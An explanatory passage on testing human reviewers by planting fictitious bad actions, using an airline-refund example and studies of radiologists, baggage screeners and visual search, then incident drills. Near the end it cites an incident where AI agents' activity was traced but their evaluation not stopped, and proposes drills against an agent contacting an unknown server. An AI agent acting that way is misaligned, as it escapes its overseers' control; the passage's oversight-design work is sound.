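The airline could mix fictitious refunds that break its rules with the real ones that its employees review to enforce those rules. The fictitious refunds would not be connected to the payment system, so approving one would move no money, and a message would then reveal that it was a test. Evans and colleagues used similar safeguards. They invented the patients' names and numbers, kept the added cases out of official records, and told radiologists about a planted case only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

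The more refunds the airline plants, the more precisely it can estimate its employees' catch rate. Suppose they catch 80% of the planted refunds. If the airline plants 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 61% to 91%. With 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. If they catch all 100, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate.

Suppose ten airline employees each review 200 refunds a day, and one refund in 100 is a bad one planted as a test. The team will see 20 planted refunds a day, or 100 in a five-day week, so the airline can estimate the team's overall catch rate within a week. If 1 real refund in 10,000 is bad, the team would need about 500 working days to see 100 bad ones, and the airline might never learn about those the team missed.

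Comparing individual employees takes longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% on average. This means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before the scores have consequences for anyone. By the standard formula for longer tests, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 threats and reaching 0.9 about 390. An employee who sees two planted cases a day would reach 100 after 50 working days and 390 after 195. If checking refunds is like screening luggage in this respect, the airline could judge its team quickly but would need most of a year to judge an individual fairly.

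The airline should also measure how often employees reject good refunds, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted bad refund. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of cabin luggage, some screeners never raised an alarm when the machine had added no threat, while one raised an alarm for 19% of such bags. Evans and colleagues planted as many healthy cases as cancers, so they could count both missed cancers and false alarms.

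### What the plants cost

Planting a few faults takes little time, but it may not make employees more alert. In the hospital, the added cases raised the share of cases with cancer to only about 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers.

Larger numbers can change how people search. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people screened 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. The researchers interrupted this with ten bursts of 40 bags with feedback, and half of those bags contained a target. People then missed no more of the rare targets than the common ones, but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* calls this the only one of seven remedies that improved detection of rare targets, although Chen and Howe report that frequent decoys also helped if they were in the same category as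 the target.

Chen and Howe then tried a more open approach, telling people that they had added many extra targets. The additions raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this approach with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets was unconvincing. In the first experiment, the average time they took to decide that an image contained no target also rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds.

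False alarms could be expensive for the airline. The radiologists' miss rate was 18 percentage points lower in the laboratory than in the clinic, and their false alarm rate was 7 points higher, though the rise in false alarms could be due to chance. An employee who reviews 200 refunds a day meets a bad one every 50 working days. If frequent plants changed that employee's rates by the same amounts, the employee would catch one more bad refund about every 280 working days and wrongly reject about 3,900 more good ones in that time. Catching one more bad action might justify that many false alarms if the action could destroy the company's records, but not if it would cost €500.

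Frequent planting also changes what the airline measures. If employees catch 88% of bad refunds when half the refunds they see are bad, that rate won't apply to an ordinary day. The airline should plant few cases if it wants an accurate catch rate, but it may need to keep planting many if it wants employees to stay alert.

Employees need to know that the airline uses plants, even if they don't know which refunds are fictitious. At one plant per 100 refunds, an employee would see about 100 fictitious bad refunds for every real one. Someone who found a strange refund might reasonably assume it was another test and not report it. Airports avoid much of this confusion by telling screeners immediately whether a threat was fictitious and searching the bag if it wasn't. The airline could similarly send every rejected refund that wasn't a plant to an investigator.

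Trust will suffer if managers use the scores to punish people, especially when the scores mostly reflect chance. Tiredness could also distort the scores. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. The airline could compare catch rates early and late in a shift before deciding how long its reviewers should work.

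### Incident drills and unfamiliar cases

Drills test how a team responds once an incident has begun, rather than whether one employee notices a planted bad action. AWS recommends quarterly game days, in which the operations team causes failures in a realistic environment to test its alarms, written procedures and response under time pressure.

Drills can help teams detect problems sooner. Siqueira reports in *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution* that a programme of live experiments and drills reduced the average time to detect a problem by 73% and exposed ten hidden weaknesses. The programme also introduced automation and five new measurements, so the drills may not account for all of the improvement.

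A drill involving agents should include the decision to stop them. The responders to the June 2026 alert at OpenAI worked out what the agents were doing but let the evaluation continue, so practice in tracing activity would not have been enough by itself. The airline could send its team an alert about a fictitious agent that was contacting an unknown server. It would then measure how long the team took to find the agent, withdraw its access and preserve the records, and check whether anyone on duty believed they had the authority to do so.

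Those steps would be useful in many kinds of incident. Recognising an unfamiliar problem is harder to practise. Becker and colleagues had students search displays of letters for a T or an O, both of which were rare. Some blocks contained 50 extra planted targets, with feedback. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding the real Ts but not the real Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O.

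A further experiment tracked students' eye movements and found that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often. They had learned from practice where to look, but there was no sign that they were examining more of the display.

This result suggests that planted cases may not prepare staff for surprises, but the targets were simple shapes chosen to have nothing in common. In the earlier baggage experiment with bursts, people improved even though they practised on different guns and knives from the ones they later had to find. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Practice may therefore carry over to new examples of a familiar type, but less well to a new type.

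The airline can test this on its own staff. It might regularly plant five types of bad refund with feedback, and occasionally plant a sixth without any. Becker and colleagues found that infrequent planted cases without feedback produced no measurable improvement, so a few cases of the sixth type should show how employees handle one they haven't practised. If the catch rate rises from 70% to 85% for the five practised types but stays at 70% for the sixth, the airline should use 70% to estimate how many unfamiliar failures its staff would stop.
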